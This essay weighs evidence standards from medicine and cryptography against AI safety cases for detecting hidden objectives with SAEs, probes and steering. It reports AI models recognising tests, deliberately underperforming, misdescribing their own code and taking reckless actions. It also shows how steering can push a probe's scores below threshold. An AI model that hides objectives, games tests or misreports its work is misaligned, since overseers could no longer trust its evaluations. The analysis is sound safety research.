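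Surveillance after approval is supposed to catch what the trials missed, but it can be slow. The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. Heart attacks are so common that doctors had little reason to blame a painkiller when a patient had one. In a trial published in 2000, patients taking rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made rofecoxib, suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after a trial against a placebo showed that the drug itself raised the risk.

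### How much a mechanism should count

The FDA used to expect two trials by default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the new draft shifts the focus to one trial plus confirmatory evidence. This makes understanding the mechanism more important. The FDA warns that one trial at the usual threshold may not be enough if researchers don't understand the disease or the drug well, because the drug was less likely to work in the first place.

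Let p be the chance, before the trial, that the drug works. Suppose the trial detects a working drug 90% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 2.5% of the time. The share of passing drugs that are useless is

0.025(1 − p) / [0.025(1 − p) + 0.9p]

This is about 3% if p is 50%, and 20% if p is 10%. Requiring a second trial reduces the 20% to under 1% if the two trials don't share a flaw. The FDA notes that, for this reason, two trials with different designs can be more persuasive than two identical ones. A mechanism therefore has the same role as an assessor's prior belief about software, and a company can make up for a weak mechanism with more testing.

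The FDA also lets a company support a drug with trials of similar drugs, or with trials of the same drug in a related disease, if the mechanisms are similar enough. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) proposes another route for tailored therapies when a genetic disease has too few patients for a randomised trial. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) reports that the company must identify a specific abnormality with a clear connection to the disease, and that the therapy must target it directly. The explanation makes up for some of the missing trial evidence, but only where biologists understand the cause unusually well, and nobody understands hidden goals in AI models that well.

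Philosophers disagree about whether trials are enough even in ordinary cases. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in "Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences" (2007) that establishing a cause normally takes evidence both that it makes a difference to the outcome and that some mechanism could produce that difference. Otherwise the association might have some other source.

Jeremy Howick argues in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011) that good trials can be enough evidence for a treatment, and that reasoning from mechanisms has often harmed patients. After a heart attack, people with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. Encainide and flecainide suppress irregular heartbeats, so doctors prescribed them widely to these patients. When researchers later ran a large trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a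 placebo. Howick still accepts reasoning from a mechanism if the mechanism is understood completely enough and the reasoning accounts for the treatment's other effects.

Defenders of Russo and Williamson reply that the two require only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Lithium is then not a counterexample, but the requirement also becomes much easier to meet. Howick seems right that a trial can show whether a drug worked in that trial without evidence of a mechanism. Mechanisms are harder to do without when doctors want to know whether the drug will work in patients unlike those in the trial, or whether they can replace it with something similar.

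### Lemons, limes and scurvy

The British navy made a replacement of this kind in the nineteenth century. Alice Henderson Smith investigated it in 1919, and Kenneth Carpenter's *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C* (1986) recounts it. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on six pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The navy began issuing lemon juice generally in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

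Nobody knew why lemon juice prevented scurvy, but many doctors credited its acidity. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which came from British colonies. Limes are at least as acidic, and people often used the two names interchangeably. But lime juice contains much less vitamin C, and preparation and storage destroyed much of that. For years hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors got fresh food in port before they could develop the disease.

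Polar expeditions had no such ports. Scurvy crippled the British Arctic Expedition of 1875–76, and an official inquiry blamed its commander, George Nares, for sending out sledging parties without lime juice. Many of the worst cases were men who had gone without any juice, so the expedition was an imperfect test of limes. The inquiry's finding also cast no doubt on the juice itself. Doctors later lost confidence in it, and many came to believe that tainted tinned meat caused scurvy. The disease returned on Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which began in 1901.

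The navy's mistake was to trust an explanation that made limes look like a safe substitute. This doesn't quite fit the lesson people sometimes draw, that without an explanation nobody knows which substitution is safe. A surgeon with no theory might have repeated Lind's trial with limes and found the problem.

Researchers also didn't need the full explanation to discover the mistake. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found that guinea pigs can get scurvy. During the First World War, Harriette Chick and colleagues at the Lister Institute in London used guinea pigs to compare the juices and found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as lemon juice. Chemists did not identify vitamin C until the 1930s. So people can make a substitution safely without knowing how the new version works, if they can measure whether it still does the job.

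According to the FDA's draft, a company can change a drug's form, for example from a capsule to a tablet, without a new effectiveness trial if the body absorbs and clears both forms in a similar way. The company has to know which molecule is active, which the navy didn't know, but it doesn't have to know how the molecule works.

SAE developers made a similar substitution when they replaced the geometric median with the ordinary mean. The change was harmless in most models but left most features dead in a layer of ModernBERT-Large. Developers can detect that problem immediately by counting dead features, but they have no equally good test for whether an SAE can still represent a hidden goal.

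### Why people trust AES

In a Windows on Theory post on the alchemy dispute, Boaz Barak compares cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. The Vigenère cipher, for example, was considered unbreakable for about three centuries, until Charles Babbage and Friedrich Kasiski independently found a general way to break it. Shannon proved in 1949 that perfect secrecy requires a random key at least as long as the message, which is impractical for most purposes. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman showed how to base security on a clearly stated mathematical problem that people believe is hard.

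Modern cryptographers depend on things they can't prove. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data, has no proof of security. A general proof that ciphers like it resist every efficient attack would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous unproven conjecture in computer science. Cryptographers trust AES largely because people have tried to break it in public for more than 25 years and failed.

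The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised much of the early effort. In 1997 it invited anyone to propose a cipher, and the next year it accepted 15 candidates. The designers published every detail and attacked each other's work at open conferences. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in 2001 it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Daemen and Rijmen had reasons for their choices, and they proved that the patterns used in differential cryptanalysis, a leading attack, hold over four rounds of the cipher with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰. AES is therefore partly explained, but the proof covers only attacks that were already known.

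AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in 10 similar rounds. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds, which lets them measure the security margin instead of estimating it, as engineers often must. In 2000 the best attacks reached seven rounds, and they still reach only seven. The best published attack on all ten is only about four times faster than trying every key and still needs about 2¹²⁶ steps.

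This evidence also comes from a search that found nothing, as it does when an audit finds no hidden objective. It is much stronger than the evidence from most audits because cryptographers have shown that they can find flaws. They have broken many other designs with the same skills, and anyone who broke AES would become famous. An intelligence agency might keep a break secret, though, so the public record can't rule one out.

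### MD5, SHA-1 and SIKE

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. They fail if someone can produce a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Ron Rivest designed MD5 in 1991. Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its main component in 1996, and Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions in the full function in 2004. Wang and two others described a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and researchers at Google and a Dutch institute produced an actual collision in 2017.

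So users of both functions had years of warning, and many ignored it. The makers of Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to disguise it as a genuine Microsoft update.

SIKE was broken with much less warning. It was a candidate for NIST's standards for cryptography that resists quantum computers, and the method behind it dated from 2011. In July 2022, the same month NIST advanced it to another round of review, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on an ordinary computer. They relied on a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. The mathematics was available throughout those eleven years, but too few people knew both it and cryptography. The number of years a method has survived is therefore a poor measure of how well people have tested it.

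### What AI found in 2026

AI has made it much cheaper to attack a design thoroughly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The practical damage to larger versions is less certain. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) estimates that HAWK-512 has at most 108 bits of security, below its target of 128, and speculates that it could have as few as 81.

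*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. HAWK's two years of review were weaker evidence of its security than they seemed, and the same may be true of other designs that few people have studied.

Mythos also made the best attack on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical, since it requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under the secret key. Aumasson thinks the more significant result may be that the model found nothing better, let alone an attack on the full cipher. But the model at first refused to try seriously, on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. It made progress only after a researcher pushed it to look for new ideas. If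 the team had stopped before then, its failed search would have been very weak evidence that no better attack exists.

Some cryptographic designs fail even though the hard problem behind them remains hard. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find eight published constructions that fail at their stated settings or don't meet their claims. One was a commitment scheme, a digital version of a sealed envelope, which its owner could open to reveal any message. Each failure came from how the designers had used an assumption, not from the assumption itself.

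The most important target so far has been lattice cryptography, the basis of NIST's main standards against quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one of these standards, ML-KEM, now protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. The best practical attacks ignore this structure and treat these lattices as being as hard to break as generic ones.

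In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal model, that exploits this structure. It beats earlier attacks when one dimension of the structure, n, is extremely large, but ML-KEM fixes n at 256. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimates that using the algorithm to attack even the weakest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards and wants organisations to adopt them faster.

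A result about enormous inputs can overturn a theory without affecting real computers. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a standard assumption about the minimum time needed to solve some problems. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The lattice result is more worrying because CIRG expects people to improve it, and nobody knows whether the improvements will make it work on inputs of practical size.

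CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems that make a broken scheme quick to replace. This protects against some failures that longer keys would not, depending on which schemes people combine. Most users of ML-KEM pair it with an older algorithm that protects them against today's computers. A quantum computer could break the older algorithm, so the pairing would not help against an improved version of Anthropic's attack.

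### Nature, opponents and AI models

Drug regulators can rely on averages and error rates because nobody is searching for ways to make an approved drug fail. Bacteria do evolve resistance, but a finding that a drug lowers blood pressure can hold for decades. In cryptography, attackers search for the one input that works, so a cipher that resists 99.9% of attacks is broken.

AI safety tools can face either kind of problem. Features die because of an average in the activations, which involves no opponent. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them is closer to an opponent, whether or not it intends to deceive, and so is a developer who trains a model until a probe stops firing. A detection rate measured on ordinary model organisms is weak evidence about the last two cases.

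| Condition | Medicine | Cryptography | AI safety tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the cases that matter | Trials in the intended patients | Attacks on the cipher itself | Mostly planted flaws, often in small models |
| A method that stays the same | The same molecule for decades | AES unchanged since 2001 | Recipes and models change within months |
| Stated limits on use | Dose, patients and purpose | Key sizes and approved uses | Few stated limits |
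| People rewarded for finding failures | Regulators and some researchers | Researchers worldwide | A small number of outside teams |
| Failures that come to light | Often, sometimes after years | Anyone can check a published break | A missed goal may leave no sign |

AI researchers do have some advantages. They can plant a flaw in a model, which doctors can't ethically do to patients, and they can repeat an experiment thousands of times. Outsiders can also try to make published SAEs and oracles fail, though usually not on the commercial models that a safety claim is about.

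Stability may be the hardest condition to meet. AES earned its reputation because people attacked the same cipher for 25 years, while Anthropic's ghost grads lasted about three months. A developer could publish one detector, keep it unchanged, and pay outsiders to train models with hidden goals that it misses. The results would apply only to that detector and to models like those in the contest, but those models would contain flaws designed to defeat the detector, which most collections of model organisms lack.

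To interpret the results, an auditor would also need to know how hard the outsiders had tried. CIRG has asked AI companies which ciphers they attacked, which ones resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

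## How AI safety cases treat tools that are not understood

An auditor who knows how hard people have tried to defeat a detector still needs an explanation of how far the result supports the claim that a new model is safe. The developer writes that explanation in a safety case, in a form that other people can challenge.

Many recent AI safety cases have claims, evidence and arguments, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model has no hidden objective". Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

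Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of using these parts, in 2021. Each step in the argument needs a side-claim, which gives the reason the step is valid in this case. If the evidence is that an SAE showed no feature for a hidden objective, the side-claim is that the SAE would have shown one if the model had the objective. Unexplained tricks such as mean subtraction usually matter to whether the side-claim holds, and people have to consider them once they write it down.

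Assessors then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. One defeater here is that most of the SAE's features may be dead. The developer can answer it with evidence by counting the dead features, change the argument, or accept the doubt and record it. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to continue until they no longer expect new information to overturn the conclusion. An unexplained trick makes this standard hard to meet, because nobody can predict where the trick will stop working.

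### Four tests of understanding

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that a developer can now produce a convincing safety case that nobody understands, especially if an AI wrote parts of it. They take their account of understanding from Catherine Elgin. On this account, people understand a subject if they are committed to a connected body of information about it that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence, and lets them draw conclusions that aren't obvious. Some of that information can be false, so the account allows for what Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods. Barrett and colleagues turn the account into four tests.

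Internal coherence means that the argument is valid, its parts agree with each other, and it survives a search for defeaters. An unexplained trick can meet this standard if the developer treats it consistently. For example, the developer can't call its SAE exploratory in one chapter and rely on its negative results in another. If the case counts an SAE and a probe as independent checks, it must also give a reason to believe that no single trick or assumption could make both fail.

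Tethering means that the claims have enough evidence behind them. Barrett and colleagues weigh evidence with confirmation theory, which compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. A simple measure is

P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

When a tool that never raises false alarms finds nothing, the ratio is about 17 if its detection rate is 94%, but only 1.2 if the rate is 16%. An unexplained trick can pass this test too, because the ratio depends on detection rates that people can measure, but they have to measure them on models similar enough to the new one.

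Simplifications also have to be true enough for the decision. Barrett and colleagues distinguish felicitous falsehoods, which people know are inaccurate but use because they make something important easier to see, from assumptions, which may or may not be true. Most tricks would do badly by this standard because of the assumptions behind them. For example, people who search for a hidden goal with an SAE assume that the goal has its own direction in the activations. To defend that assumption as true enough, they would have to know roughly how it is false and why the SAE would still reveal a goal spread over many directions.

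A safety case is externally coherent if it agrees with findings from elsewhere, or if the developer can explain the differences. Comparing SAE recipes would have revealed such a difference, because Google DeepMind kept the subtraction at the encoder's input and Anthropic dropped it. If an assessor had asked why, someone might have measured γ sooner.

These tests help assessors find problems but don't produce a score. Two assessors could disagree about the same case because Barrett and colleagues don't say how much coherence or tethering is enough. They also warn about pathological coherence, where a case is coherent only because someone left out the facts that don't fit.

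### What the decision-maker has to admit

The decision-maker also writes a personal statement, whose main claim is that they understand enough to make this decision. They have to show that they understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why they are making this decision rather than another. They should be able to explain, reason about, challenge and revise each of these, and predict how it would respond to a change. In one proposed exercise, an expert plants an error in the safety case for the decision-maker to find. In another, the expert changes something, such as the reliability of a control, and the decision-maker records a prediction of the consequences before hearing the answer.

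Decision-makers can also rely on someone else's understanding if they state why this is justified, which Barrett and colleagues call warranted deference. This works for a tool that an engineer can explain, but not for an unexplained trick, because nobody understands why it works. Barrett and colleagues met the same problem with a proposed control that looks for harmful behaviour assembled across several changes to a program. They concluded that deference couldn't help because there was no established practice to defer to. Decision-makers can still defer to the people who tested a trick, but only about what the tests showed.

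The statement includes a list of what the decision-maker does not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each gap. If it doesn't, the gap is harmless ("felicitous ignorance"). If it does, the decision-maker has to fill the gap, defer with good reason, or not decide. Barrett and colleagues' example of a harmless gap is not understanding the inner workings of an evaluation when only its result matters.

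A loose reading of this example could excuse almost any unexplained trick, since most tool users care only about results. The register would be more useful if the signer also had to record whether the decision depends on the tool giving correct results in conditions where nobody has tested it. It does when a team uses an SAE to search a new model for a hidden goal.

### The two trials

Four people with backgrounds that included safety engineering and philosophy tried the method over 12 weeks. They invented a company, RobotCorp, that wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. Their main claim was that, over three months, the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, defined as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They allocated half of this risk to human malice and split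 the rest equally between mistakes and scheming, which left 1 in 40,000 for scheming. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with tests alone would take 120,000 three-month trials without a failure, or 30,000 years with one copy running. The team acknowledged that it had not derived the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything.

The team hoped to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. In it, Google DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming because it lacks stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). But the argument covers only use inside Google, under Google's oversight. Reviewers took "severe harm" to mean over $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. The evidence came from behavioural tests, with noisy human results for comparison, and the comparison reversed on two of the five stealth tasks. The situational awareness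 tests also had no safeguard against a model that deliberately did badly.

The team then examined four simplifications in Google's argument and found that none was true enough. One was that an AI's stealth is like a person's, which no good evidence supported.

Barrett and colleagues report that the method led the team to add checks on the agent's code and physical limits on the robots that the code can't override. The team also went from deciding whether to use the agent to deciding whether to fund more work on the controls. When it compared its safety case with British guidance on employees who betray their employers, it noticed dangers it had missed, such as the agent influencing RobotCorp's staff.

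In a personal statement, the team member who wrote about the safety argument listed three poorly understood items, including how well the controls would perform, and said the decision depended on all three. They also felt uneasy because the argument looked so complete.

For the second trial, the team sketched how the method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That argument is about AIs that don't exist yet, so its evidence has to support theories about a whole class of systems, whereas RobotCorp could measure a particular system. The team could still apply the tests and identify the less justified parts of the argument.

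Nobody took the exercises in the personal statements, so it is unknown whether the exercises can show if a decision-maker understands a case or has only memorised it. The team had no evidence yet about how well the new controls work, so it could support few of its claims, and it didn't estimate the remaining risk. Bloomfield, who developed the method, also supported the team. No other team worked on the same problem with an ordinary safety case. The trials are good evidence that the method helps people find problems, but they don't establish that people find more with it than they would in a careful conventional review.

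### Whether evidence from inside a model fills the gap

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests are enough for claims about bias, robustness or whether a model has some ability, but that they can't show a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides one during the tests leaves the same record as a model without one. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary commitments and concluded that many presuppose evidence that outside testers can't get. That conclusion is partly their interpretation of what the documents imply, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original text.

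Behavioural tests cannot catch a model that hides its objective perfectly. A model that hides it imperfectly will fail some tests, so the value of the tests depends on how often they catch such models. Recorded activations may also look normal if the objective affects the model only in situations that the testers never create. The weights would still differ from those of a model without the objective, but nobody can read an objective directly from the weights.

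Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer supports a claim with three kinds of internal evidence, and an outside verifier repeats the work in a secure computing environment. The three kinds are a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and activation patching, which replaces some of the activations with those from a different input to find out which parts of the model cause a behaviour. They don't claim that interpretability can fill the gap by itself.

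To pass, the probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, meaning at least a 95% chance of scoring a random positive example above a random negative one. Seth and Sankarapu base the threshold on a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose deception probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Even that false-alarm rate would produce about 100 alarms in 10,000 honest answers, so someone has to judge which alarms are real, and that judgment can be wrong. In runs that a grader had flagged as cheating, Fable 5.2 had misdescribed what its own code did, but when peralice examined the runs, the grader at first seemed to have bugs.

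Developers also usually choose the layer for a probe, the training examples, the tokens to average over and the threshold by trying several options. In the pilot, Seth and Sankarapu require patching to have an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations but give no reason for that number.

Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in safety cases into seven overlapping families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. People trust a probe because it was right on labelled examples, which is an empirical reason, although its output seems to belong in the mechanistic family because it comes from the model's activations. Calling the result mechanistic could make readers think somebody knows the mechanism.

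Seth and Sankarapu write that the strongest objection to their own proposal is that it could replace one kind of fragile evidence with another. They reply that agreement between three lines of evidence is harder to get by accident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison before and after training can use the same direction as the probe. If the probe has learned to detect role-play instead of deception, the comparison may only show that safety training changed how the model represents role-play. Patching is more independent, because it tests whether changing the activations changes the model's behavior.

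The pilot's biggest limitation is that it can test only claims that a model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing to help make biological weapons. The verifier also has to be able to check the claim on examples. A claim like "This model has no hidden objective" doesn't qualify. A successful pilot would therefore mostly strengthen claims that behavioural tests already support fairly well. Seth and Sankarapu accept that if internal evidence can't be reproduced, governments should ask developers for narrower claims.

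### How much developers rely on interpretability

Anthropic publishes the most detailed arguments about misalignment. In its first such report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and wrote that the report was "not currently load-bearing" under its safety policy. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic (2026) put the work on model internals under the heading "Exploratory interpretability investigations".

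By August, in a new edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misalignment had eight main claims, and none of them mentions interpretability. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four supporting reasons:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
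- Experience with training processes designed to go wrong suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Interpretability would probably count towards the assessment, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, which makes it one part of one reason in four.

Anthropic is more confident in the conclusion than in any of the four reasons. This is sensible if the reasons would fail separately, but two of them might fail together. Anthropic presumably knows how its earlier models turned out partly from similar assessments, so if its tools miss some kind of problem, both the earlier models and the new ones could look safe. Anthropic does list relevant limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may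 be harder to find than it expects.

Anthropic relies more openly on interpretability when it reports that something is present. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". *Section 4a*, a summary of the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, describes similar findings that did not show up in the model's written reasoning. A team can check a positive finding like this, but not a negative one, by changing the activations and watching the behaviour.

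The testing of Mythos Preview also shows how easily a search can miss things. Before giving its staff wide access to the model, Anthropic tested the model's alignment for 24 hours, with about 12 lines of work in parallel. The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most worrying behaviour, which was discovered only later.

Anthropic's published measure of evaluation awareness relies on an investigator with interpretability tools to review each transcript and a judge to score it from 1 to 10. On the scale that cheema quotes, the 43% for Mythos 5.2 counts only transcripts that score 6 or more, where the interpretability readings connect the awareness to a choice the model made. A transcript where the model recognised the test but the readings showed no such connection would score 5 or less, so the model could have recognised more than 43% of the tests. Errors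 by the investigator or the judge could move the figure in either direction.

In at least one important risk rating, new evidence from events has mattered more than new evidence from model internals. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 and referred readers to the August report for the reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists a section of the next system card that also updates the risk "as a Delta", meaning as a change from before. Reusing an earlier argument saves work, but someone has to check that the tools behind it still work on the new model.

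Outside review has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine the argument but not rerun the tools. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

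Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 relies on tests of behaviour and on the company's oversight. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor reading GPT-5's written reasoning flagged deception in 2.1% of answers, compared with 4.8% for the older model o3. This kind of monitoring doesn't require an SAE or probe, but it works only while models write down the reasoning that matters, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported that they increasingly don't need to.

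### A worked argument

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a new shopping assistant has no hidden objective of promoting one company's products. This is much easier to support than a claim that it has no hidden objectives at all, because the team knows what to look for. The argument might go like this:

1. The team trains 40 models to have the objective and 40 similar models without it.
2. It fits a probe that separates the activations of the two groups.
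3. It builds a steering vector for evaluation awareness and subtracts it from the assistant's activations, so that the assistant treats tests as real.
4. It runs 2,000 shopping conversations with the steering on. The assistant shows no bias, and the probe stays below its threshold.
5. It concludes that the assistant doesn't have the objective.

Every step before the conclusion depends on choices the team may not be able to explain, and the conclusion depends on the results carrying over to the new model.

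| Step | What is unexplained | What could replace it or back it up |
|---|---|---|
| Training the 80 models | Why one training method hides an objective better than another | Several methods, including copies, and some models made by outsiders |
| Fitting the probe | The choice of layer, tokens and threshold | Settings fixed before a final test on fresh models; a separate search of the training data |
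| Building the steering vector | What else the contrasting prompts change besides awareness of a test | Vectors from differently worded prompts; random vectors as a control; records of real use in place of tests |
| Steering the assistant | How strongly to steer, and at which layer | Results for a range of strengths; planted models that behave well only when they recognise a test |
| Using the probe during steering | Whether steering changes the probe's readings | A new measurement of the detection rate with steering on |
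| Drawing the conclusion | Whether the detection rate holds for the new model | An explanation that predicts it; monitoring after release; a narrower claim |

The team could easily overlook the effect of steering on the probe, because each tool may work well by itself. Let h be the activations, w the probe's weights and v the steering vector. The probe's score is w · h plus a constant. If the team subtracts αv at the layer the probe reads, the new score is

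new score = old score − α(w · v)

Suppose the threshold is 3, α is 4 and w · v is 0.5. Steering then lowers every score by 2. A model with the hidden objective that would have scored 4 now scores 2, and the probe misses it. This could happen if the models in the first step tended to represent the objective and the test together. The team can remove the part of v that lies along w, which makes w · v zero, but it then has to check that the altered vector still suppresses the awareness. If the probe reads a later layer, the effect is harder to calculate, so the team has to measure it.

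The team's doubts about the new model may matter more than the quality of the probe. Suppose it thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance the assistant has the objective. The whole procedure catches 36 of the 40 planted models, which the team takes as a 90% detection rate, and raises no false alarms. A clean result then reduces the 10% to about 1.1%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the procedure doesn't work on the new model and would find nothing whatever the truth. The chance of missing the objective rises from 10% to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 28%, and the final figure is

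(0.1 × 0.28) / (0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9) ≈ 3.0%

A perfect score on the planted models would reduce this only to 2.2%, while halving the doubt about the new model, with the probe unchanged, would reduce it to 2.1%. After a point, the team would do better to study what makes a probe carry over from one model to another than to keep adjusting the probe.

The team could also make the decision depend less on these tools, as the RobotCorp team did when it put physical limits on the robots. For example, a separate program could choose and rank the products by published rules, and the assistant would be allowed only to describe them. The assistant might still describe one company's products too favourably, but it couldn't hide a competitor's. An auditor could check the ranking program without knowing anything about the assistant's activations.
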